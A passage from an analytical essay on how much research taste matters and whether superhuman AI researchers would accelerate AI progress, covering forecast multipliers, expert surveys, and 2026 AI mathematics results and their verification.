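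Competition between companies can widen the pay gap further. The first company to release a better model can charge a high price until its rivals catch up, and the price of using a model of any given quality has fallen very quickly. Suppose two companies each need 12 months to build their next model, and a month without competition is worth $1 billion. A researcher who cuts one company's time to 11 months speeds that company up by only 9% but earns it $1 billion. If the rival then hires someone just as good, the advantage disappears, so both companies have a reason to bid for the same few people.

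On this view, research taste could vary quite smoothly from one researcher to the next, with nobody far ahead. That would fit with how much AI companies spend on computers, and with how often new companies have joined the leaders once they had enough money. Some people go further and suspect that there is little room for improvement above the best human teams. High pay doesn't support that conclusion, because if a 9% advantage is worth $1 billion, companies would bid heavily for the best researchers whether the limit of ability is just above them or far above them.

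A company that hires a top researcher may also be paying partly for information, because top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. Many top researchers manage teams too. That is a different kind of explanation, because a manager whose judgement guides a hundred people's work does have a large effect on progress. Finally, companies may overestimate how much researcher quality matters, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

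Pay is therefore weak evidence for forecasts of how much a superhuman researcher would add. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite high pay for top researchers as one reason to think ability matters a lot even when computing power is limited. Epoch AI points out that if a hundredfold pay gap came from a hundredfold gap in quality, simulating a top researcher might speed up progress much more than simulating an average one. If the superstar effect causes most of the pay gap, the advantage of simulating a top researcher could be much smaller. But Epoch AI doubts that people who expect an intelligence explosion rely much on pay as evidence.

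### When star researchers change employers

Economists learned a lot about leading biologists by studying what happened after they died. Studying the many moves between AI companies might reveal something similar. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that two prominent researchers left Google in a single month, Noam Shazeer for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper for Anthropic. Meta spent heavily to recruit leading researchers for its superintelligence group, but several soon left. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up, lost four of its co-founders within a year.

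Such departures can interrupt projects, unsettle colleagues and force companies to pay repeatedly for the same small group of people. Axios describes these effects but does not measure how any move changed a company's research results.

Measuring the effect would be hard because AI researchers choose when to leave and where to go, whereas the biologists did not choose when to die. Top researchers say they care about access to computing power and influence over what a company builds, as well as money, so they may join companies that are already about to do well. If a company hires a star and buys many more computers in the same year, nobody can tell from its next model which helped more. That model may also have been well under way before the star arrived.

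Trade secrets make the comparison harder still. A researcher who changes companies can bring knowledge of which methods worked, while the old employer keeps that knowledge too. The new employer may therefore gain more than the old one loses, even if the researcher's judgement is ordinary. Results over several years could help separate the effect of secrets from that of judgement, because old secrets lose their value as methods change, whereas good judgement should continue to help. Apple is already suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple employees, and alleges that OpenAI obtained confidential information from people it was considering hiring.

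### What researchers say about their best colleagues

Forecasters have no measurements of this, so they have asked researchers to guess. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go "if everyone in your company was as good as the best" than if everyone was as good as the company's median. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 times before they saw the answers.

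When asked only about research taste, respondents gave a median answer of 3.25. If taste and the other skills multiply together, the other skills account for a factor of about 1.9. The respondents therefore seem to think their best colleagues stand out more in choosing and interpreting experiments than in carrying them out.

Every real company already has some excellent researchers, so a company with only median researchers is imaginary. Kokotajlo and Lifland wanted to know how much faster a real company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one. They assumed that the real company lies halfway between the two imagined ones on a logarithmic scale. Under this assumption, the company with only top researchers would progress 2.5 times as fast as the real one, because 2.5 is the square root of the 6.25-fold difference between the imagined companies. The respondents did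 not give this figure. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the 90% range at 1.25 to 5.

Eight people are too few to establish much, especially since they are friends of the forecasters and may share their views. They may also remember their colleagues' famous successes better than the failures. In the physics data, luck accounted for most of the variation between single papers, so a colleague with one spectacular result can easily seem more able than they are.

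The question was also about replacing everyone, which is very different from adding one person. If the best researcher is worth 6.25 median researchers and the company follows the sum rule, replacing one median researcher out of 1,000 with someone as good as the best would speed up the company by about 0.5% at most. If the company already follows its best researcher's judgement, a second person of the same ability would do little to improve its choice of direction. So one more top researcher might hardly matter, even in a company that would be several times as fast if all its researchers were that good.

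### The multipliers in *AI 2027*

Those eight people's answers have strongly influenced a well-known forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that their superhuman AI researcher would speed up progress in AI software by a factor of 25. Their main calculation starts with an ordinary company and changes it one step at a time.

| Change | Factor |
|---|---|
| Every researcher works 30 times as fast, with the same computers | 7 |
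| The company has 30 times as many researchers | 3 |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 |
| The AI researchers are less diverse than people | about 0.5 |
| All together | about 26 |

The factor of 7 is much smaller than 30 because the faster researchers would have only a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. To estimate how much this would slow them, Kokotajlo and Lifland used an informal poll in which six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would progress with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer was 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at leading AI companies depends more on computing power, and then extrapolated to a thirtieth. They report 22%, but their formula gives about 26%, which would raise the factor from about 7 to about 8.

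The factor of 3 for extra researchers comes from listing what they could do, such as watching experiments as they run and stopping the unpromising ones early, checking each design for mistakes, and pursuing theoretical work that needs few computers. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the allowance for lost diversity a wild guess, with a range from roughly a quarter to almost 1.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's second calculation uses Forethought's interviews about 30 fast copies of each employee. They put the typical answer at about 5 times the current pace of AI progress. They doubled this to isolate the effect on software, because about half of AI progress comes from additional computing power. They then multiplied by 2.5 for the higher quality of staff, which gave about 24.

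The close agreement between the two calculations, which surprised Kokotajlo and Lifland, is weaker evidence than it seems because both use the same factor of 2.5 for better researchers, from the same eight friends. Without that factor, each gives about 10 for the effects of speed and numbers. The agreement therefore supports the estimated value of having many fast researchers, but there is still only one estimate of the value of having better ones.

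A third calculation multiplied together the estimated gains from separate ways AI researchers could help, such as running smaller experiments, finding mistakes sooner and choosing better projects. The result was 417, much higher than the first two, and Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected it as too high. Forethought's interviewees also estimated the gains from separate improvements, and these multiplied to about 14, nearly three times their typical answer when asked directly for the overall gain. Long lists of gains probably count some benefits twice, but people may also underestimate a total when they guess it directly.

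Kokotajlo and Lifland raise the multiplier from 25 to 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher. By definition, the gap between this system and the company's best researcher is twice the gap between the best researcher and the median one. They assume that taste matters most once AI does all the engineering, so they use the survey's figure of 3.25 for each median-to-best gap. Two such gaps give 3.25², or roughly 10, and 10 × 25 is 250.

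Only the extra factor of 10 depends on superhuman judgement. It rests on the assumption that a jump above the best human is worth as much as the jump from the median to the best within one company. None of the eight respondents had worked with anyone above the human range, and the survey had no question about it.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is very uncertain. They defend using judgement by arguing that there isn't enough evidence to settle the matter by extrapolation. That is a reasonable defence of making a forecast, but it means that 25 and 250 are closer to a few informed people's expectations than to measurements.

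### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The same month, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced the forecast with a new one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows AI research from the automation of coding to superintelligence, and gives research taste a larger and more explicit part. The central formula is

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput is roughly how much experimenting the company can do. It depends on coding work and computing power, and neither can fully make up for a shortage of the other.

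Because the formula multiplies taste by throughput, doubling taste doubles research effort however scarce computers are. The gain from coding eventually levels off, but research effort keeps rising in proportion to taste until taste approaches the highest level the forecasters think possible. This is a strong assumption, with little evidence to test it. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* points out that few people have studied how much AI research would speed up if taste improved.

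The forecasters assume that taste has a lognormal distribution among a company's researchers. They give the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. The ratio is similar among physicists, where someone at the 99.9th percentile had 4.1 times the median personal factor *Q*, though taste and *Q* don't measure quite the same thing.

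| Standard deviations above the median | About one person in | Research taste |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 44 | 2.3 |
| 3.1 | 1,000 | 3.7 |
| 4.75 | 1 million | 7.4 |
| 6 | 1 billion | 13 |
| 9 | 9 billion billion | 45 |

The last row describes a level of ability so rare that no human could be expected to reach it. The new model places a superintelligent AI researcher at roughly that level. If a company's best researcher is 3.1 standard deviations above its median, the AI would be 9.3 above, with a taste of about 51. That is nearly 14 times the best human's taste, somewhat more than the factor of 10 in the older forecast. The model also includes a limit on taste, which would lower the figure.

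A survey of 12 people gives some support to the assumption that taste is lognormally distributed within the human range. If it is, each standard deviation should multiply taste by the same amount near the top as lower down. The forecasters compared the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher with the gain per standard deviation between the median and the top. The median ratio was 1.01 if the answers referred to a group of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if they referred to a group of 100. Both are close to the 1 that a lognormal distribution predicts, but the forecasters advise taking the survey "with a huge grain of salt".

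The table also casts doubt on an argument in the older forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland speculated that if there were 1,000 or a million Earths, somebody on one of them might have about ten times the taste of the best researcher alive. Under the lognormal formula, the best of a billion researchers would have only about 3.4 times the taste of the best of a thousand, even though the group is a million times as large. A tenfold advantage would require a distribution with a heavier tail, or a mind from outside the human distribution. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that AI systems could be such minds, since designers can change a system's size, structure and method of learning.

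Taste may also change with experience. A researcher develops it by seeing which experiments worked, and it can go out of date as the field adopts new methods. A brilliant newcomer who knew every published result might still need to see many new experiments before judging well in an unfamiliar area. Taste would then depend partly on experiment throughput, and multiplying the two as if they were independent would overstate what a newcomer could do with few computers.

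### One exceptional researcher in a company of 1,000

To apply the formula to a whole company, the forecasters must combine many people's tastes into one number. In the December 2025 version, they used the mean. This is a form of the sum rule, so no individual can matter much.

Suppose a researcher whose taste is nine standard deviations above the median joins a company of 1,000. Before the newcomer joins, the company's mean taste is about 1.09, slightly above the median because a lognormal distribution has a long upper tail. The table compares the mean rule with two cases in which the newcomer directs every experiment. Experiment throughput is the same in every case.

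| How the company chooses experiments | Taste before | Taste after | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's taste counts equally | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.04 |
| The best researcher directs everything, before and after | 3.7 | 45 | 12 |
| Everyone's taste counts equally before, and the newcomer directs everything after | 1.09 | 45 | 41 |

These factors are very close to those in the invented laboratory whose newcomer could contribute 40 units, because that person was about as exceptional. Here the differences come entirely from who chooses the experiments. If the newcomer directed only a tenth of the experiments and the others kept choosing the rest as before, progress would still be about 5 times as fast. Directing 2.5% of them would double the speed.

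Time would limit this if the newcomer were one person working at human speed. If 1,000 researchers each started one experiment a week, someone working a 40-hour week would have 2.4 minutes to think about each experiment. The newcomer would do better to choose a few broad directions and leave the details to the other researchers, whose taste would then still matter. An AI system could instead run copies of itself to examine every experiment.

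Critics of the model have objected that the mean gives top researchers too little weight, because those researchers set the direction for other people. If the best 0.3% have a taste of 3.7, the mean rule gives them only about 1% of the company's total. The forecasters accepted the criticism and said they had meant to replace the mean but had run out of time. They said a more faithful version would be complicated, because it would have to track how much computing power each person or AI system can use for experiments. They also acknowledged that the model leaves out how human and AI judgement might complement each other.

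The older forecast implicitly gave top people more weight than the mean rule does. It placed existing staff halfway between an all-median and an all-best company. With the survey's figure of 3.25, this put their collective taste at about 1.8 times that of the all-median company, compared with 1.09 times under the mean rule.

Giving top people more weight would reduce the predicted effect of AI. In the model, AI systems replace the researchers whose taste is worse than theirs, so once AI matches the best human, the whole company has that person's taste. Under the mean rule, this raises taste from 1.09 to 3.7 and makes progress 3.4 times as fast. But if the best human already directs everything, the company's taste improves only once AI surpasses that person. At the superintelligent taste level of 51, before any limit on taste is applied, the total speedup from better taste would then be a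 factor of about 14 instead of 46.

The critics also questioned whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would have 50 times better research ideas. The forecasters replied that the limit on taste makes the gains smaller than the simple formula implies, and cited the 12-person survey as support within the human range. Their reply answers the worry about unlimited growth, but the figure of 50 still has no direct support, because a survey of human colleagues can't cover ability beyond the human range.

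### Taste that improves itself

In the new model, improvements in taste can also compound, because AI systems with better taste improve AI software faster, and better software produces systems with better taste. If software progress does take off without more computers, AI Futures Project expects better taste to be the main cause. It calls the most extreme case a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of the AI speed-up take less time than the last.

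Whether this happens depends on how quickly taste improves and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Under Lifland's median assumptions, each doubling of software efficiency improves AI taste by about 19%. But the next doubling needs about 24% more research effort to arrive as quickly, so taste doesn't quite keep up. Each doubling of the speed-up then takes about 20% longer than the one before.

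The two percentages are close enough that modest changes can reverse the outcome. In 38% of the simulations, successive doublings get faster. In 17%, they speed up at least as sharply as in the older forecast, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The forecasters attribute most of the change since then to a lower estimate of how quickly AI taste improves. They based the new estimate on how quickly AI systems had moved from ordinary to top human performance on other measures, which may be a poor guide to taste.

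Besides taste, the model includes growth in computing power and some further gain from continued automation of coding, so AI can still reach superintelligence fairly quickly when the taste-only condition fails. Lifland thinks the model may be too cautious, partly because companies with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments. He puts the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years at 60%, compared with 43% in the model.

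These forecasts also define "superhuman AI researcher" differently. The older definition included thirtyfold advantages in speed and numbers. The newer one requires only that the system can replace the company's human researchers and give the company the research taste it would have if they were all as good as the best of them. The older multiplier of 25 therefore can't be applied to a system that meets the newer definition.

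### Would replacing researchers triple the pace?

Other forecasters have been more cautious. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study on whether automated AI research would lead to much faster progress. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

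The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups considered a future in which AI systems do better than human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. Neither group thought it would mean much if AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, since many of them already expected that by 2027.

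A stronger condition had a much larger effect on the experts' forecasts. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a tripling more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The experts therefore seem to see a large difference between completing a month-long project and replacing the people who do research. One participant wrote that novelty and open-ended planning seem important for speeding up AI research a lot, and that RE-Bench doesn't capture them well.

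A threefold increase in the growth of effective compute is a demanding test, because effective compute includes computing power as well as software. If each accounts for half of current progress and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to improve 5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a fivefold speedup in software progress from AI that automates only coding, well before it matches the best researchers. The experts' 20% is therefore much lower than *AI 2027* would suggest.

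The deadline explains part of the difference. If progress in 2027 were no faster than usual, 2028 would have to bring five years' worth to meet the threshold. A forecaster could expect AI researchers to have a huge effect and still give a low probability because those researchers would arrive too late. The answers also come from only 18 people, some of whom may have understood the question differently. METR describes the results as only suggestive. Just one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR notes that the eight are not representative of AI experts in general.

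## What have AI systems achieved as researchers so far?

AI systems now do enough research that we can check some of these forecasts against results. The record is clearest in mathematics, which is also where an exceptional researcher should help most, because a proof needs no experiments and often only a few people are working on any one problem.

The research record of AI systems changed quickly. In October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The claim was false, because GPT-5 had only found solutions that were already published. The following February, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from a public challenge and believed that about half of its answers were correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

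By August, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made progress on ten long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the model found the mathematical arguments, while OpenAI's staff helped write the manuscripts and computer-checkable proofs. In September, a newer, unreleased model produced a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. A month later, OpenAI published that model's results on 372 more problems.

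Before the October release, the mathematician Timothy Gowers thought AI had improved within the year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

### A test with a fixed budget

AI companies mostly publish their successes, which makes it hard to know how often their models fail. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that counts the failures too. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing 1,217 problems posed by Erdős, chose 68 of the 652 still unsolved in August 2026, looking for the most difficult and interesting ones. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five of similar quality.

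Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while two older OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none.

Epoch AI then let Astra try again, often with more money. The table covers all of Astra's attempts.

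| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| All the others | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts, which would have odds of about one in seven million if every attempt had the same 7% chance. The problems clearly differed a great deal in difficulty for Astra. It solved two of them every time and never solved most of the others, like the robot in the apple-picking model that clears the low branches but can't reach the top.

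Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so Astra probably needed longer attempts, not just more of them. Longer attempts were not enough to solve the rest, even though the 192 attempts cost an average of more than $1,100 each (over $220,000 in total), well above the cost of most of the successes. Epoch AI tried most of the unsolved problems only two to five times, so Astra might solve a few of them with many more attempts. However, its average chance of success per attempt on these is probably below 2%, because at 2% there would be only about a 3% chance of 172 failures in a row.

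A better model seems to have solved problems that extra attempts could not. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and OpenAI's October release accounted for many of them. That is 12 more than Astra had solved about two months earlier. OpenAI called the newer model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

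This is some of the best evidence so far that more copies of a researcher can't always replace a better one. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because Astra had to write its proofs in Lean within the budget, which can be much harder than finding them. When an earlier OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Astra may have failed on some problems because it couldn't formalise a proof it had found. OpenAI's newer model may also have had more time or money for each problem.

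### Hundreds of results in a few weeks

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. If all the claimed full solutions are right, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or about 6% of those it tried. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so most needed a general argument.

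OpenAI also said that a single AI agent with a single prompt had produced almost all of the results (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). The average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this cost $100 to $1,000, about the same as most of Astra's successes in Epoch AI's test.

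If each of the 4,000 attempts had taken three hours, one copy working continuously would have finished in about 16 months. Running copies in parallel cut this to weeks, but one copy could apparently have found most of the same proofs. This suggests the quality of each attempt mattered more than the number of copies. The 16-month figure may be an underestimate, because OpenAI's average covers the published results and the failed attempts may have run for much longer.

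The most striking result is a claimed proof by OpenAI's model about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the function's important zeros, the points where it equals zero, have a real part of 1/2. These zeros are known to lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Near the edge at 1, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a region that narrows farther up the strip. The claimed proof rules out any with a real part above 7/8. If it is correct, the number of primes below *x* differs from the standard prediction by at most roughly *x* to the power 7/8.

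The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," in a post quoted by Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. This result has a Lean proof, which someone outside OpenAI has also checked. But OpenAI did not use its standard procedure to get the result, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing. The manuscript describes its main contribution as making two existing methods work together, so the model may have succeeded without inventing much.

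### How many of the results are correct?

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. By late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still counted three withdrawals. It quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain possibly serious errors.

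Less than half of the work came with a computer-checked proof, and the share depends on whether one counts manuscripts or problems. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports such proofs for 300 main results from 719 manuscripts, or 42%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports them for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%.

Even a Lean proof establishes only that the formal statement is true. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem, and nobody had done this for the whole collection when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. The match is less doubtful for the zeta result than for most, because its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function.

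Some unchecked results also depend on others. One manuscript claims to settle whether an algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three arguments independently had a 90% chance of being correct, the whole proof would have a 73% chance.

Checking all the results will take a long time. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He said that only one had a formal proof and that mathematicians would need time to accept the results.

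### Would people have found these results anyway?

In the waiting-time model, how much sooner an AI system brings a solution depends on how many people could have solved the problem, and that number seems to vary enormously across the problems AI has solved so far. We therefore can't tell how much sooner the solutions arrived just from the length of the list.

One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a version of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how much space is needed to fit lines pointing in every direction. Hong Wang had won a Fields Medal in July for work on a closely related problem, so human mathematicians may not have been far behind. They seem to have been much further from the zeta result, which the mathematician Frank Calegari called an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved" without the Riemann hypothesis itself. If experts weren't looking for such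 a result, the model may have brought it forward by decades.

How much OpenAI's model sped up work on the Navier–Stokes problem depends on what it is compared with. The problem was almost 90 years old, and the model took 88 hours to produce its solution and another 17 to formalise and check it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. But OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list that includes Navier–Stokes. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already been working on the problem, and alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denies.

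If someone else was about to publish a solution, OpenAI's model may have saved only weeks. But OpenAI had reportedly heard that Anthropic had solved at least one of the problems, so the other solution may also have relied on AI. Without any AI, mathematicians might have waited many more years. A single model can therefore speed up research only a little even if AI as a whole speeds it up a lot.

Some problems may have stayed open only because nobody had asked a model to solve them. One of Astra's August results was that nonsofic groups exist, which settled an open question in algebra. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes an observer who pointed out that two other models had since proved the same thing in ordinary chats. But the task is much easier for someone who already knows that a proof exists, because they know which answer to aim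 for and that the effort is worthwhile.

### Has mathematics sped up?

Nobody appears to have measured how much faster mathematics is progressing because of AI. The result would depend on what counts as progress. Suppose mathematicians in some area normally solve ten notable problems a year and understand all ten solutions. If AI raises the number of solutions to 100 a year but people can understand only 20 of them, solving has sped up by a factor of 10 and understanding by a factor of 2.

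Mathematicians' understanding may well lag behind the results. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The quality varies, however. Another mathematician told Scientific American that the manuscripts he had read cited other people's work better than he had expected from OpenAI's earlier results.

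The September solution had already led 28 Fields medallists to warn that AI companies could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding, and more than 8,000 colleagues signed their letter. The disagreement is partly about what mathematics is for, but the issue also affects how fast research moves. Working on a hard problem often produces methods that help with other problems, and mathematicians may lose those methods if they receive only an unreadable proof.

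Checking and reading may not remain a bottleneck. If it took one person two weeks to check each of the roughly 420 manuscripts without a formal proof, that person would need about 16 years to check them all, but 100 people would need only about two months. The harder limit is that very few people have the expertise to judge any given manuscript. AI systems could also build on each other's results without waiting for people to understand them. Four other manuscripts in OpenAI's release already cite the zeta result, so a mistake in an unchecked result could spread just as quickly.

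### Is the model a superhuman mathematician?

OpenAI's unreleased model may already be better at finding proofs than any living mathematician. No person could make progress on hundreds of open problems across nearly all of mathematics in a few weeks. Much of that advantage comes from speed, breadth and the ability to run many copies, but the zeta result also suggests unusual depth. The model failed on more than 90% of the problems, but this is weak evidence against its depth, because the best human mathematicians would presumably also fail on most of them. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the failures, which would help show whether they have anything in common.

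Research also involves choosing questions and writing up results. Much of the model's writing is poor, and it isn't clear how often it chose its own questions. Some mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that the model had posed certain problems itself, because the problems were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked whether it had. If it did, the model may have some of the taste in problems that people have usually supplied.

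So even the strongest example is an imperfect test of what one superhuman researcher would add, because the model's skills are uneven and OpenAI can run many copies of it while people select the results and deal with the consequences. A human mathematician equally good at finding proofs would probably have published fewer results, explained them better and spent longer deciding which ones were worth finding.

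### Open-ended research in machine learning

Machine-learning research is harder to judge because no program can check whether researchers asked a good question or drew the right conclusion from their experiments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly.

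Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail. The judges had also already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them less willing to accept a different approach. Still, the outcome is consistent with the earlier test in which faster chips did not improve AI agents' papers. Once agents can write the code and run the experiments, they are held back by difficulty in deciding which experiments would answer the question and what the results mean.

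AI has advanced unevenly as a researcher, partly because success is easier to check in some kinds of research than in others. An AI system working on mathematics can try many arguments, discard those that fail, and use the proof checker Lean to confirm reliably when it has succeeded. An agent doing open-ended research has no equivalent check. It may complete every experiment correctly and still produce a paper that experts consider worthless.

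### Can AI models recognise good research ideas?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement directly, using AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one scored at least two points higher than the other and the researchers felt confident about their scores.

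AI models then judged which proposal in each pair was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while other human researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as random guessing would, although both were among the strongest models on general tests.

Because the test had only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Fable 5 is therefore probably worse than the human researchers, but the test is too small to show that it is better than chance. On 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. When both proposals addressed the same question, the models may have given too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it.

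People found the task hard too. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only about 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised this to 77% by adding the discussions and keeping only confident judgements with large gaps in score. The remaining pairs should be the easy ones, so the models' poor performance on them is a bad sign. But the low initial agreement suggests that a typical expert's first impression of a proposal is a very noisy guide to its value.

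No one carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts rather than which proposals would have worked. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them, even if it was right. The test can therefore show that a model lacks ordinary human taste, but it cannot show that a model's taste is superhuman.

*TasteVal*, which is unrelated to *TASTE*, had more favourable results. It found that stronger models make faster progress with the same computing power for experiments. The results may differ because the tests measure different skills. In *TasteVal*, a model can learn from each experiment before choosing the next, and the result is a measurable improvement, whereas in *TASTE* it has to judge a whole research project from a written description, without feedback.

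A model could therefore be very good at improving a training method step by step but poor at deciding which problems in AI safety matter. If so, forecasts that give AI a single level of research taste may overestimate progress in research whose results take years to judge, and underestimate it in research with quick, clear feedback.

### Has AI sped up research at AI companies?

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them. Despite this rise, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

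These findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up factor of only 1.35. In Jones's model with θ = −1, where the company can also spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks, the limit is about 1.8. Both calculations overstate the speed-up, because Claude doesn't work instantly and people still have to supervise it. They also assume that 26% of the work takes up 26% of the time or the budget, which may not be true.

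The same formulas suggest that the pace could soon change more noticeably. In Jones's model, the maximum speedup is 2x when AI takes over about 29% of the budget and 4x when it takes over half. Under Amdahl's law, AI must take over at least 50% to double the pace. So if Claude's share kept rising quickly and the pace still didn't double, that would be evidence that the remaining work is a severe bottleneck or that Claude mostly leads the less important projects.

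The pace of progress is hard to interpret because AI research may be getting harder, which would hide some of Claude's effect. To isolate the effect of its latest model, a company could randomly assign similar projects to teams with and without it and compare their progress. A company that believes its model helps would expect this experiment to slow the projects that go without it.
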